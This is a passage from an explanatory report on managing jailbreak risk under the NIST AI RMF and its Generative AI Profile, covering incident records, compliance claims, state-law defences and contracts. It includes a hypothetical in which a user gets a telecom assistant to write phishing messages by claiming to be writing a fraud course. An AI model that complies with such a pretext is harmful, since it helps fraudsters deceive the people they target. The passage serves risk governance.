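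Under Manage, the company has to decide how to respond to this result. The framework's options include mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting the risk. The company could avoid the risk by restricting the assistant to prewritten answers, or transfer some of the financial loss to an insurer. It decides to launch with the classifier and accept the remaining risk, partly because the assistant cannot send the messages itself.

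Three weeks later, the company's monitoring shows that a user obtained four phishing messages by telling the assistant they were helping to write a course on fraud. The company closes the user's account, warns its customers and informs the model's supplier. It then restricts the assistant to approved text whenever a user asks for something like a billing notice. The testers add the fraud-course approach to their collection and repeat the whole test, which returns the company to the Measure function.

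| Function | Records the company would have |
|---|---|
| Govern | Refusal policy, launch threshold, name of the responsible manager, supplier contract |
| Map | Description of the assistant's users and access, entry for phishing in the risk register |
| Measure | Both test reports, with the attacks used, scoring rules, model version, dates and uncertainty |
| Manage | Signed launch decision with the accepted risk, incident report, changes made, result of the new test |

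GV-4.3-002 suggests a minimum set of fields for the incident report, including the system, the reporter, the date, a description and the people affected. The set has no separate field for the attack technique, the model version or the safeguard that failed. The company should add all three, because it can only check whether a repair worked by repeating the attack on a known version of the system.

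These records also show that the manager approved the launch on a measured rate of 0.5%, although the test could not rule out a rate above the company's own limit. The manager may have had good reasons, but an auditor or a customer's lawyer could reasonably ask for them.

### Is this compliance?

Compliance with the AI RMF is hard to define because NIST does not enforce it or certify companies against it, and an organisation may choose which outcomes to pursue. By contrast, the European Commission can fine a model provider that neglects its duties under the AI Act.

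Measure 1.1 lets an organisation leave a risk unmeasured if it documents that choice. The phone company could have recorded that it did not test for jailbreaks, pursued other outcomes carefully and still truthfully claimed to use the framework. That claim would not show whether the assistant resists attacks.

A more specific claim is easier to check. If the company announces that it tests for jailbreaks every quarter under MS-2.6-007, customers can ask to see last quarter's report. If no report exists, the company may have deceived them, which consumer protection law generally forbids even when the testing was voluntary.

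### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Following NIST's guidance can help a company defend itself under state law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting someone to commit a crime. A company has a defence if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

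The Texas act has two other defences that may matter more for jailbreaks. One covers a company that discovers a violation through red-teaming, whether or not it followed the profile. The other applies when someone else uses the company's system in a prohibited way, as in most jailbreaks. A company would also seldom have the harmful intent that the main prohibitions require if a stranger jailbroke its chatbot. The defence for following the profile thus gives companies a reason to keep good records, but it probably protects few of them from liability they would otherwise face for a jailbreak. It also applies only to cases under the act, so a fraud victim who sued the phone company for negligence would not have to overcome it.

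Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a defence to companies that found a violation, for instance through red-teaming, corrected it, and otherwise followed the AI RMF or a comparable framework. But the act covered discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would not have applied to a jailbreak used for phishing. Colorado postponed the act in 2025, before anyone could use the defence, and the 2024 text may not reflect what the state requires now.

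These laws give the guidance a legal effect it does not have by itself. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their report creates no legal requirement and no defence under any law. Texas legislators created a defence by referring to the latest version of a different NIST document, so a future revision by NIST could change what a Texas company has to do without another vote in the legislature.

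A contract can make the guidance binding anywhere. The profile suggests including security requirements in contracts (GV-6.1-004) and reserving the right to evaluate a supplier's processes and standards (GV-6.1-006). A buyer can enforce a clause that sets specific requirements, such as running at least 500 test attacks before each major change, reporting the success rate and fixing any universal jailbreak within 14 days. A promise to "align with the AI RMF" is difficult to break, because the framework leaves so many decisions to the organization using it.

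GV-6.1-009 recommends checking vendors of generative AI against databases of incidents and vulnerabilities before buying. If a large buyer, such as a government department, required this check and a recent jailbreak test for every bidder, the guidance would in practice be mandatory for companies that wanted its business. A small supplier might find the paperwork expensive, and a department that accepted a signed statement instead of test results would gain little from the requirement.

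Courts and regulators may also use the guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that the Cyber AI Profile, then a preliminary draft, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is a forecast from a law firm that advises companies on such matters, but it is plausible. A plaintiff who accuses a company of carelessness needs some account of what a careful company does.

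Records can help either side in such a case. The phone company could use them to show that it tested its assistant, repaired a weakness and responded quickly to the fraud. The plaintiff could use them to show that the company launched the assistant without establishing that it met the 1% limit. That second use may tempt companies to write less down, but a company with no records would have trouble showing that it had taken any care.

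### Does a good process make a model harder to jailbreak?

One objection to relying on the AI RMF is that a company can follow a careful process and still offer a model that is easy to jailbreak. Suppose a second phone company keeps equally thorough records, finds that 40% of test attacks succeed, and sets its tolerance at 50%. Both companies have evaluated their systems, documented the results and stayed within their own limits. A buyer who knew only that both "follow NIST" could not tell which assistant was safer.

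NIST acknowledges that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, and that using the framework does not by itself create the right incentives. A company under pressure to launch has an obvious reason to test with old jailbreak prompts that many models already block, and the framework does not prevent this.

The best reply is that resistance to jailbreaks changes too quickly to be judged by a single test. A company that passed a demanding test in March and then stopped checking may be more exposed in September than one that started with a worse result but monitors its system and fixes the problems it finds. The process also covers harm that a jailbreak success rate does not measure. The phone company's assistant could not send messages to other people because someone had considered its access in advance, and that protection holds even when a jailbreak works.

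This reply is persuasive only if the process includes serious tests and someone outside the team can check them. GV-3.2-001 recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, but the framework does not require companies to publish the results. The second company can therefore withhold its 40% figure, which would be damning if its customers could see it.

A buyer can get around this by asking for the test reports, with their dates and attack methods, and by repeating a sample of the attacks. Another source, such as FAR.AI's standard for safeguards or a limit in the contract, can set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. The AI RMF is then useful for deciding who runs the tests, how often, and what happens when the system fails one.
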